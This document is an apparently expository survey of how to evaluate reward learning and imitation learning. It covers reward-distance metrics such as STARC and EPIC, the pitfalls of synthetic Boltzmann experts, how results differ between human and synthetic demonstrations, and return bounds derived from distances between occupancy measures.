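A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. It also bounds worst-case regret both above and below, so a large distance means that optimising the wrong reward could lead to high regret. EPIC has no such lower bound, and it can assign a positive distance to rewards that always rank policies identically. Skalse and colleagues compared the two on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found a correlation with regret of 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

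One drawback of a STARC distance is that it describes one environment's dynamics, whereas EPIC's guarantee carries over to others. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that estimating $V^\pi$ can be nearly as demanding as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. The estimate can also be poor in tasks with continuous states. On Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should have been 0 but came out at about 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the opposite reward. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order. An evaluator who uses such a distance should therefore report the score of a shaped copy next to that of the inferred reward.

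### A good policy can come with a bad reward

Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards on PointMaze, where a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They trained agents from scratch on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better. They computed EPIC distances from three samples of transitions: one from a random agent, one from an expert and one that mixed the two.

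| Reward used for training | EPIC, random runs | EPIC, expert runs | EPIC, mixed runs | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons of trajectories | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
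| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two AIRL rewards were useless for training a new agent, even in the original maze. But the policies AIRL trained alongside them earned −5.4 and −5.1 there, about as much as an agent trained on the true reward, so an evaluator who looked only at return would have missed the problem with the rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions AIRL's own policies made, but not on those a new agent tries while learning.

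Mirage is a reward designed to make the distances misleading. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it is higher. Random agents rarely get there and experts are even less likely to, so with only random or only expert runs, Mirage came out closer to the true reward than both of the learned rewards that worked. Only the mixed runs revealed the problem, because they reached more of the maze. A reported EPIC distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the transitions came from.

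### The synthetic expert follows the rule the algorithm assumes

To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm needs a choice rule, an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. A common one is the Boltzmann rule,

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta\, r(a)),$$

under which better options are more likely and $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks them. In tasks with many steps, the long-run return from taking the action replaces $r(a)$. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with learning rewards from people's choices between outputs, still describes this as the standard model of human decisions and says that researchers usually keep $\beta$ fixed.

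The Boltzmann rule removes much of the ambiguity. For example, an expert whose reward was zero everywhere would act at random under this rule, so purposeful demonstrations exclude that reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that if the expert follows the rule, an algorithm that assumes it will, given enough data, find a reward that ranks all policies correctly, though not necessarily the expert's exact reward. The same is true of maximum causal entropy, a related rule in which the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

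The usual test is circular if the researcher generates the expert's demonstrations with the same rule that the algorithm assumes, because a theorem already guarantees success with enough data. The test can still catch programming errors, poor optimisation and inefficient use of demonstrations, but it can't show whether the rule describes how people behave.

Suppose that someone repeatedly chooses between options A and B, and A is the default. They have no preference, but they take A 80% of the time out of habit. The Boltzmann rule makes the odds of A over B equal to $\exp(\beta(r_A - r_B))$, so the algorithm infers

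$$r_A - r_B = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \frac{\ln 4}{\beta} \approx 1.39 \quad\text{at } \beta = 1.$$

The true gap is 0, and more data doesn't correct the algorithm's estimate. The standard error falls from 0.25 after 100 choices to 0.025 after 10,000, which only makes the estimate of a nonexistent preference more precise.

A synthetic expert built from the rule never produces this error, because it can't take A 80% of the time without preferring A. It does so only when A's reward is 1.39 higher, and the algorithm correctly infers that gap. If the two rewards are equal, the expert takes each option half the time and the algorithm infers a gap of 0, which is also correct.

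Changing $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem. As *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) notes, choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards, so setting $\beta = 2$ only halves the false gap. Habit can even make the algorithm infer the opposite of a real preference. With $\beta = 1$, if B is better by 0.5 and habit multiplies the odds of choosing A, the default, by 4, the person takes A 71% of the time, and the algorithm infers that A is better by 0.89.

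The walkers in the previous section were trained by reinforcement learning, so their policies needn't follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. But such a policy is usually close to optimal for its reward, which is roughly what these algorithms assume, and nothing in its training makes it tend to choose defaults.

### What happens when the rule is wrong

The Boltzmann rule mishandles near-identical options as well as habit. Suppose a person is indifferent between A and B, and someone adds a near-copy of A. The person may go on choosing B half the time and split the rest between the two versions of A. The Boltzmann rule would then make B look better than either version by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the rule isn't really a model of limited reasoning, because someone who followed it exactly would have to know the exact value of every option.

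One solution is a better rule, such as the one in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which adds a fitted bonus for repeating the previous action so that repetition doesn't have to count as preference. A similar bonus $b$ for the default would help here, but it can't be estimated from a single arrangement of the options. With A as the default, the data give only $\beta(r_A - r_B) + b = \ln 4$, which fits any split between preference and habit. If the researcher makes B the default and the person switches to taking B 80% of the time, then $b - \beta(r_A - r_B) = \ln 4$ as well, and the two equations together give $r_A - r_B = 0$.

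Even this conclusion assumes that the person doesn't value defaults for their own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone can never supply such an assumption. They split a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some of the simplest are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed policy. In another, they perfectly pursue a copied reward like the one in the three-state table. In a third, they pursue the opposite of that reward and get every decision wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a bias and what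 counts as a preference.

How much error each rule tolerates depends on what the evaluator wants from the reward. Skalse and Abate found that an algorithm that assumes an optimal expert tolerates no error. An algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann rule still learns which policies are optimal as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes. It ranks all policies correctly only if its sole error is in $\beta$. The default-taker doesn't meet even the more lenient condition, because they take one of two equally good options much more often than the other.

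In their later work, Skalse and Abate measured errors with a STARC distance. They proved that neither the Boltzmann rule nor maximum causal entropy guarantees that a small error in the observed behaviour leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Two opposite rewards, each scaled down almost to nothing, both lead to nearly random choices, so a slight change in the behaviour can switch the inferred reward from one to the other. Assuming even a slightly wrong discount factor can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true reward, which means the two are nearly unrelated.

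These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong rule led to large errors in the reward, but a more accurate rule reduced them.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse reward error separately from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and imitator's trajectory distributions. They call a problem well-specified if some reward in the algorithm's class reproduces the expert's trajectory distribution exactly, and misspecified otherwise. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the squared reward error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The divergence falls at the same rate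 towards the lowest level that the class allows.

The result holds in misspecified problems too, but the error is the distance to the best-fitting reward, which needn't be the reward the person actually has. The default-taker makes the difference clear. Suppose that the algorithm can assign rewards only to A and B, not to being the default, and that $\beta = 1$. With unlimited data it would end up here:

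| | A is always the default | A and B take turns as the default |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred gap between A and B | 1.39 | 0 |
| Error against the person's true gap | 1.39 | 0 |
| Divergence from the person's behaviour, per choice | 0 | 0.19 |

When A is always the default, the problem is well-specified because a gap of 1.39 reproduces the person's choices perfectly, but the inferred reward is still wrong. When the default alternates, the problem is misspecified and the algorithm never learns to predict the person's choices, yet it infers the correct reward. "Well-specified" therefore means that some reward can reproduce the person's behaviour, even if it misrepresents their motives. A close match in behaviour is weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct.

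### Why known rewards are still worth testing on

One reply to the circularity argument is that researchers have no alternative. Nobody can look up a person's true reward, so researchers can check recovery only when they chose the reward themselves. Gleave and colleagues accept that comparisons with the true reward are rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest training a stand-in for it on a large set of human data, or looking for clusters of similar rewards learned by different methods. Both could help, but methods that share a choice rule will also share its errors, so they would all infer that the default-taker prefers A.

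The other reply is that a correct reward is worth having because it can transfer. In the changed maze, a policy trained for the original one ran into the wall, while new agents trained on the two accurate rewards did about as well as one trained on the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly say that the trajectory distribution is what matters if the agent stays in the same environment, but that recovering the reward matters if it has to work in a new one. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a reward may be easier to interpret than a policy, and that it lets an agent outperform the person it learned from.

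The argument from transfer is sound, but it requires a more accurate reward than demonstrations may provide. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the error doesn't show. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard choice rules can guarantee transfer to new dynamics or a new discount factor, even when the expert follows the rule exactly. The maze results also give inverse reinforcement learning little support, because the two rewards that transferred came from reward labels and comparisons, while the two that AIRL learned from demonstrations failed in both mazes.

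Researchers can also check an algorithm against a known reward when the expert doesn't follow the rule the algorithm assumes. For example, they can write a synthetic expert that has equal rewards for A and B but takes the default 80% of the time, then see whether the algorithm gives a reward gap near 0 or near 1.39. The same test works for other biases, such as a discount factor that differs from the one the algorithm assumes. If the recovered reward is meant for transfer, they can also train a new agent on it in a changed environment and report the return there.

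## Why results on synthetic experts may not carry over to people

A synthetic expert scripted to take defaults tests a method against one human habit, but real people's demonstrations contain all their habits at once, including ones nobody has thought to script. Orsini and colleagues found that the methods that do best with synthetic experts sometimes aren't the ones that do best with people. They warned that testing only on synthetic demonstrations could favour algorithms that do badly with human ones.

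### The same tasks with two kinds of demonstrator

They built one adversarial imitation agent with more than 50 adjustable choices, including the reward formula, the classifier's inputs and the reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran it in eight environments. Five were locomotion environments such as Walker2d and Humanoid, and in the other three a simulated five-fingered hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. All eight had demonstrations from a synthetic expert, and the door and hammer environments also had a set from a human operator, which made ten tasks in total. Each task came with 11 thinned demonstrations.

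The main experiment trained about 25,000 agents per task, each with a random combination of settings. An agent's score was its normalised return averaged over training, with each task's demonstrator scoring 1. Each option, such as a particular reward formula, was judged by the score that only 5% of the agents using it beat. Someone who tried 13 random combinations with that option would have about an even chance of doing that well. Because everything else varied at random, the results are unlikely to depend on one lucky configuration.

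Good settings were rarer with human data. On the door task, the top tenth of agents finished training with a score of at least 0.72 when the demonstrations were synthetic, but only 0.25 when they were human. On the hammer task, the figures were 1.08 and 0.46. The best settings also changed:

| Choice | Synthetic demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | AIRL's, $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ | GAIL's, $-\ln(1-D)$ |
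| Classifier's input | States and actions, on most tasks | States without actions |
| Regularising the classifier | Helps on harder tasks | Helps more |
| Best regulariser | Usually spectral normalisation | PUGAIL |
| Classifier's size and learning rate | Less critical | Smaller and lower work better |

The first two rows are reversals, while most of the others are differences of degree. Regularisation stops the classifier from memorising its examples. Human recordings need more of it, which Orsini and colleagues take as a sign that they have more quirks to memorise. PUGAIL, the regulariser that did best on human data, allows for the possibility that some of the agent's behaviour already looks like the expert's.

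### How people's demonstrations differ

People pause during demonstrations. Suppose someone holds their hand still for about 20 time steps to think before reaching for a door handle. The recorded action in that state is "do nothing" 95% of the time and "reach" 5% of the time. A policy that always picks the most likely action will never move, and one that averages the two will move at a twentieth of the proper speed. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained earlier methods on such data and saw robots pause indefinitely in certain states.

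A policy that chooses at random in the recorded proportions does better, because it also waits 20 steps on average. But it sometimes reaches at once and, about one time in twenty, waits more than 60 steps. The person's choice depended on how long they had already waited, which the current state doesn't show. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists past actions, the history of the episode and the control device as other possible influences on what people do.

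The human demonstrations for the door and hammer tasks also varied in length, because the operator decided when each one was over. Some ran past 200 steps, but the agent had to continue for exactly 200. The operator wasn't trying to maximise the simulator's reward, which on the door task is highest when the door is fully open. A person may stop slightly before that. Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the hammer demonstrations were failures. The human demonstrations averaged a return of 796 on the door task, compared with 2,882 for the synthetic expert, and 3,071 on the hammer task, compared with 12,794.

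Synthetic experts can behave differently from people. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of robot learning, notes that motion planners move more smoothly and directly than human operators, while reinforcement learning may find strategies a person wouldn't demonstrate. Smoothness can make a large difference to the learner. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), people remotely controlled a robot to fit gears together, either alone or with a program that corrected their movements. Given the same number of successful demonstrations, a policy trained on the assisted data inserted the gear in 9 of 20 attempts, while one trained on the unassisted data never did. The unassisted recordings often contained abrupt recoveries and accidental contacts.

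It's less clear how much it matters that several actions can be reasonable in the same state. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), a study of behavioural cloning for robots, reports an "absence of multi-modality", so having several reasonable actions may not be what makes human data difficult in every robot task.

### Why a bounded distance might suit human data

To explain why the best reward changes, Orsini and colleagues start with the divergence that each reward minimises when the classifier is perfect. AIRL's reward minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from agent to expert, which is infinite if the agent ever visits a state the expert never does. GAIL's reward minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). It penalises doing something the expert never does no more heavily than leaving out something the expert does.

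Suppose that a person opens the door in 120 steps and stops. The agent has to do something for another 80 steps, and suppose that its hand spends them in positions that aren't in the recordings. Even if the agent matches the person perfectly until then, 40% of its time goes on unfamiliar states:

| Share of time in states the expert never visits | Kullback–Leibler, agent to expert | Jensen–Shannon |
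|---|---|---|
| 40% | infinite | 0.16 |
| 70% | infinite | 0.34 |

Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence can distinguish an agent that copies the expert as well as the episode length allows from one that copies much worse.

Real classifiers aren't perfect, so the penalties in training are large instead of infinite. If the classifier gives an unfamiliar state $D = 0.001$, AIRL's reward for that step is −6.9, enough to cancel the reward from three steps at $D = 0.9$. GAIL's reward is about 0.001, so the agent gains almost nothing from the step but keeps its reward from other steps.

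The explanation is plausible, but Orsini and colleagues offer it only as a suspicion. The mathematical link between these rewards and divergences assumes that all episodes have the same length, but the human recordings vary in length. Still, GAIL's advantage here can't come simply from a positive reward for surviving longer, because every agent's episode lasts 200 steps.

### How much two tasks can show

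The study is good evidence that the best settings can change when the demonstrator does, but weaker evidence that they changed because the demonstrator was human. The human and synthetic data differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, and Orsini and colleagues say that it is hard to draw general conclusions from two environments.

Episode length is the most obvious confounder. It is central to the explanation for the reward result, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that it also explains why actions hurt performance. An agent that must complete a movement in a different number of steps than the person took can pass through the same positions, but it can't use the same actions at the same speed. If they are right, a synthetic expert that stopped early might produce the same reversal, and human recordings of exactly 200 steps might not. Skill is another confounder, since the human demonstrations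 earned little more than a quarter of the synthetic expert's return.

Agents trained on human data are still scored by return, which is also a problem. The best of them finished with 3.7 times the human operator's normalised score on the door task and 5.6 times on the hammer task. Their return on the door task was about 3,100, higher than the synthetic expert's, so they weren't copying the operator closely. A reward that made an agent imitate a low-scoring person more closely could therefore rank lower in this comparison.

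This probably doesn't explain the whole result. Across all settings, the 95th-percentile score was 0.56 on the door task and 0.70 on the hammer task, so most agents still fell short of the person's level.

### Do other studies find the same thing?

Mandlekar and colleagues compared six algorithms on recordings from three sources: reinforcement learning agents, one experienced person, and six people of mixed ability who controlled a simulated robot arm with their phones. Only two of the five simulated tasks had machine-generated data, because reinforcement learning couldn't solve the others even after substantial tuning. Synthetic experts of this kind therefore exist only for tasks that reinforcement learning can already solve. The success rates below are for Can, a task in which the arm moves a drink can from one bin to another.

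| Method | Machine-generated | One person | Six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 65% | 95% | 86% |
| Cloning with memory | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Cloning with subgoals | 41% | 100% | 91% |
| BCQ | 75% | 89% | 63% |

BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) is a reinforcement learning method that learns from fixed recordings with reward labels. It was the best of all six algorithms on the machine-generated data but did worse than all three kinds of cloning on the human data. Cloning with subgoals did much worse than plain cloning on the machine-generated data but better than it on the human data.

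This support is weaker than it looks, because the machine-generated recordings weren't expert demonstrations. They came from agents saved at regular points during training, and most of those agents never completed the task. BCQ can use the reward labels to separate good actions from bad ones, so a dataset full of failures should suit it. In another test by Mandlekar and colleagues, one person recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions, and BCQ still did worse than plain cloning, at 45% against 64%. So failures in the data can't be the whole reason for BCQ's lead on the machine-generated recordings, although the test used only one dataset from one person.

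Zhao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training five methods on two simulated two-armed tasks, using either 50 successful scripted demonstrations or 50 successful human ones for each task. Their own method, ACT, which predicts a sequence of actions at a time, came first in every case. Its success rate at passing a cube from one arm to the other was 86% with scripted data and 50% with human data. The runner-up with scripted data fell from 27% to 1% with human data, and the other three methods scored between 0% and 3% with either source, too low to rank them. The order changed at the easier stage of touching the cube, where RT-1 beat VINN by 44% to 13% with scripted data but lost by 4% to 17% with human data.

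Human data isn't always harder to learn from, though. In *ExpertGen* (2026), two methods did substantially better on a stacking task with demonstrations derived from people than with scripted ones.

*Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares rankings directly. It trained two methods on 50 planner-generated and 50 human-controlled trajectories for each of three tasks, and the success rates from the two sources had a correlation of 0.96. This suggests that large differences between methods carry over to human data. It is weaker evidence about small differences, because one method was far better than the other on two of the tasks and both were nearly perfect on the third. The reversals that Orsini and colleagues found were between variants of the same method, where the gaps are likely to be smaller.

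Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LocoManiLab*, did find a reversal. They trained two large robot-control models on 20 household tasks for a simulated humanoid:

| Training data | GR00T N1.7 | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | 82.0% | 89.2% |
| Generated motions | 37.2% | 41.5% |
| Variations on one human recording per task | 58.2% | 51.7% |

The order changed with one kind of artificial data but not the other. Most of that change came from four multi-step tasks, on which $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded only 3.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained each model once per dataset and didn't match the datasets in size, so the reversal could come from something other than the source of the data.

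*The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) shows that an apparent effect of human data can easily disappear. ACT includes an encoder meant to capture differences between demonstrations. In the original experiments, removing it cut the average success rate with human data from 35.3% to 2%. Kang repeated the comparison with ten pairs of training runs and found that the encoder's advantage was only 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −7.0 to 13.6). In another set of runs on the cube task, policies with the encoder did 4.4 points better when Kang scored the final version of each policy, but 4.1 points worse when Kang scored the version with the lowest validation loss.

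These studies suggest that a method with a large lead on synthetic data often keeps that lead on human data, but a small lead may not last. None of them establishes how often rankings change. They all score agents by return or task success, which provides little evidence about which method copies people most faithfully.

### What to check in a paper

"Human data" can mean very different things, so the first thing to check is who or what gave the demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues used 200 recordings from one experienced operator in one dataset and 50 from each of six people in another. The human-derived data in *ExpertGen* began as six recordings, which software expanded into 1,000.

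Some researchers simulate people instead. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) did this by adding random noise to demonstrations. In an intersection driving task, its simulated teachers earned an average reward of 13.1, compared with 12.3 for real people. Similar rewards don't show that the two groups made similar mistakes, and the paper calls testing on real human data essential. More realistic scripts may help. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports that its more human-like scripted demonstrators reproduce real-world cloning problems that earlier scripted benchmarks rarely revealed.

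The number of people giving demonstrations matters because a method that works with one person's habits may not work with a mixture of several people's. On a task of fitting a square nut onto a rod, Mandlekar and colleagues found that adding memory improved cloning by 5 percentage points with one person's data and by 25 with six people's.

It matters whether a study repeated its ranking of methods on human data, with the same tasks and several training runs, and tuned every method again for the human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found that the best classifier settings changed with the demonstrator, so a method that keeps its synthetic-data settings could rank lower on human data because of poor tuning.

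## What a small distance between behaviours guarantees

An evaluator can measure the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's without knowing the reward. A small distance limits how far the agent's return can fall below the expert's under any reward in a broad class.

### From occupancy to return

The usual formula for discounted return adds up the rewards in order of time. Grouping the steps by state-action pair gives the same total:

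$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[r(s_t,a_t)]=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\sum_t\gamma^tP(s_t=s,a_t=a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The inner sum counts the visits to a pair, with later visits counting for less. The counts for all pairs add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and dividing by that total turns them into the occupancy measure. Return is therefore a weighted sum of rewards, and subtracting the agent's return from the expert's leaves only the differences in the weights:

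$$J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big[\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big]\,r(s,a).$$

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. The reward that puts the agent furthest behind pays 1 for the pairs that the expert visits more often than the agent, and 0 for the rest. The sum is then the total variation distance, and no other reward in the range can make it larger:

$$\big|J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)}{1-\gamma}.$$

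*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) proves this bound as an intermediate result. With $\gamma=0.99$, the largest possible return is 100. A total variation distance of 0.01 limits the gap in return to 1, but a distance of 0.3 limits it only to 30.

The Wasserstein version needs a reward that changes gradually. A reward is $L$-Lipschitz if its values at two state-action pairs never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between them. Moving a unit of probability a distance $x$ then changes the average reward by at most $Lx$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the least movement needed, so

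$$\big|J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)\big|\le\frac{L\,W_1(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)}{1-\gamma}.$$

*How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) states a bound of the same form. The advantage of a Wasserstein bound over a total variation bound is clearest with continuous states. Suppose that an expert always moves at 2 metres per second, an agent always moves at 1.95, and their behaviour is otherwise identical. They never share a state, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound based on it does not rule out any possible loss. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.05. If the reward is speed, $L$ is 1 and the Wasserstein bound is 5, which equals the agent's actual loss.

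The Wasserstein bound does not apply to rewards with a sharp threshold. If the walker earns one point when its hips are above 80 cm and none otherwise, two almost identical postures can differ in reward by a full point, so no finite $L$ exists.

### One distance covers many rewards

Both bounds hold whichever reward in the class is the right one. Equal returns are weaker evidence because they concern a single reward. For example, suppose the known reward pays a robot 1 for every step it stays upright. The expert and the agent both start on a garden path and never fall, so their returns are equal, even though the expert stays on the path and the agent walks straight into the flower bed beside it and stays there.

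| | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps: on the path, staying | 1 | 0 |
| Share of steps: on the path, leaving | 0 | 0.01 |
| Share of steps: in the flower bed, staying | 0 | 0.99 |
| **Return if being upright pays 1** | 100 | 100 |
| **Return if being on the path pays 1** | 100 | 1 |

The agent matches the expert's return under the known reward, although their occupancy measures don't overlap. If the owner also cares about the flowers, the agent does nearly as badly as possible.

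The example also shows that a large distance doesn't prove poor performance, even though a small distance rules out a large loss. The total variation distance here is 1, the maximum, but the robot still satisfies an owner who only wants it to stay upright.

### Different test functions give different distances

Both bounds come from asking which reward would separate the two behaviours most. An integral probability metric is a distance built on that question:

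$$d_{\mathcal F}(\rho_E,\rho_\pi)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f(s,a)]\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is a set of test functions, and the supremum is the largest gap between the two averages. If the true reward belongs to $\mathcal F$, the expert's return can exceed the imitator's by at most this distance divided by $1-\gamma$. The choice of test functions therefore determines which rewards the guarantee covers.

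| Test functions | Distance |
|---|---|
| Everything between 0 and 1 | Total variation |
| Everything that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance | Wasserstein |
| Weighted sums of chosen features, with limited weights | Distance between average features |
| Functions built from a kernel, with limited size | Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) |
| Functions that a particular neural network can represent | Neural network distance |

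MMD depends on a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two state-action pairs are. In *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding*, Kim and Park (2018) used MMD to build GMMIL, the method that did best overall in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison. Kim and Park explain how the kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. With a linear kernel, MMD compares only the averages of the features. If speed is the only feature, an agent that alternates between 1 and 3 metres per second is at distance 0 from an expert that holds a steady 2. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 also compares squares, so it detects the difference. With a Gaussian kernel, the distance is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

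*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to classify imitation methods. It calls the average of a test function a moment, and describes training as a game in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the function that best distinguishes that policy from the expert's. Swamy explains that an agent that does nearly as well as the expert under the reward that separates them most must also do nearly as well under the true reward, which is the reason to prepare for the worst case.

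Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent by minimising a distance between its behaviour and the expert's, so the same distance can be used to evaluate the agent. Apprenticeship learning seeks a policy that performs as well as the expert under every reward in a class. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) reformulates this problem as minimising the Wasserstein distance between the occupancy measures of the agent and the expert.

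GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence limits total variation, although it isn't an integral probability metric. For rewards between 0 and 1, Fan and Ramadge's version of the bound on the gap in return is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}}/(1-\gamma)$. Because of the square root, the bound shrinks more slowly than the divergence. With $\gamma=0.99$, a divergence of 0.01 still allows a gap of about 14, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 requires a divergence of 0.00005 or less.

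A low training loss doesn't establish any of these guarantees. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, point out that a classifier network can't represent every Lipschitz function, so the distance it measures can be smaller than the true Wasserstein distance. A richer network covers more rewards but needs more data for a reliable estimate. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, note that some adversarial methods save practice time by comparing the expert with a store of the agent's past behaviour, so a good match doesn't necessarily mean that the current policy is close to the expert. An evaluator should measure the distance on new runs of the finished agent.

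### Matching the expert's actions isn't enough

Developers often check a cloned policy on held-out expert recordings, by asking how often it would choose the expert's action in the expert's states. This is a different distance, and it guarantees much less. Let $\epsilon$ be the average total variation between the two policies' action distributions in the states the expert visits. For rewards between 0 and 1, Fan and Ramadge's bound simplifies to

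$$\big|J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows a gap of 100, which is the whole range, whereas a distance of 0.01 between occupancy measures allows a gap of 1.

The extra factor comes from compounding errors. Suppose an expert walks along a cliff edge and earns 1 point for each safe step. A clone that takes a wrong step 1% of the time has an action error of only 0.01. But a wrong step makes it fall, and it never gets back, so its chance of still being on the path shrinks at every step and its expected return is about 50 instead of 100. The total variation distance between the occupancy measures is about 0.5, which reflects this loss much better than the action error does.

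If the clone could always step back onto the path after a mistake, its return would be about 98, but the recordings contain no examples of this.

Swamy and colleagues compare three ways of matching the expert over an episode of $T$ steps. In each row, $\epsilon$ is the average mismatch per step that remains after training.

| What training matches | What it needs | Growth of the worst-case gap | Example |
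|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along the agent's own runs | A simulator or the real environment | $\epsilon T$ | GAIL |
| Long-run value of actions in the expert's states | Recordings only | $\epsilon T^2$ | Behavioural cloning |
| Long-run value of actions in the agent's states | The environment and an expert who answers questions | $\epsilon HT$ | DAgger |

$H$ is roughly the number of steps the expert would need to recover from a mistake. If recovery is quick, DAgger's gap grows like GAIL's. On the cliff, recovery is impossible, so $H$ is as large as $T$ and asking the expert does not improve the worst case.

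GAIL may be less effective in practice than the table suggests, because the same $\epsilon$ is harder to reach with GAIL than with cloning. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a tree in which every choice leads to a new state. With two actions and 20 steps, matching whole runs means searching more than a million paths, while cloning only has to make 20 two-way choices along the expert's path. Reaching a small distance between occupancy measures can also require the agent to make very few mistakes. On the cliff, a distance of 0.01 allows no more than about one wrong step in 10,000.

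### When cloning avoids compounding errors

The $T^2$ in the table is the classic result for cloning. It comes from measuring the error per step on the expert's states, then multiplying by a factor of $T$ to move to the agent's states. In 2024, Foster and colleagues removed one factor of $T$ for deterministic experts by instead using the probability that the agent disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode.

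The probability that the agent disagrees with the expert at some point in an episode is the same whether we follow the expert's run or the agent's, because the two are in the same states until they first disagree. If $R$ is the largest possible return, the agent's expected return is therefore at most $R$ times this probability below the expert's, and the different states the agent visits after a disagreement add nothing to this bound. The logarithmic loss fits the probability of whole trajectories, so with $n$ demonstrations the probability of a disagreement falls in proportion to $1/n$, however long the episodes are.

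An error rate of 1% per step is still as harmful as before, with a 63% chance of at least one disagreement over 100 steps. The improvement comes from bounding the chance of any disagreement in the whole episode directly, rather than deriving it from the error per step. If the reward per step is at most 1, the number of demonstrations needed for a given gap grows in proportion to the episode length $T$ rather than $T^2$.

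The $T^2$ factor returns if the learner has to fit a separate policy for each step. It can also return if the expert sometimes acts differently in the same state, as people often do, and in the worst case even querying the expert doesn't prevent this.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested cloning on tasks in which the agent couldn't observe the full state. Cloning's error grew strongly with episode length, while DAgger's grew less. The paper contrasts this with the results of Foster and colleagues, whose learner could represent the expert. It suggests that errors may compound mainly because the learner can't represent the expert, not because it has too little data.

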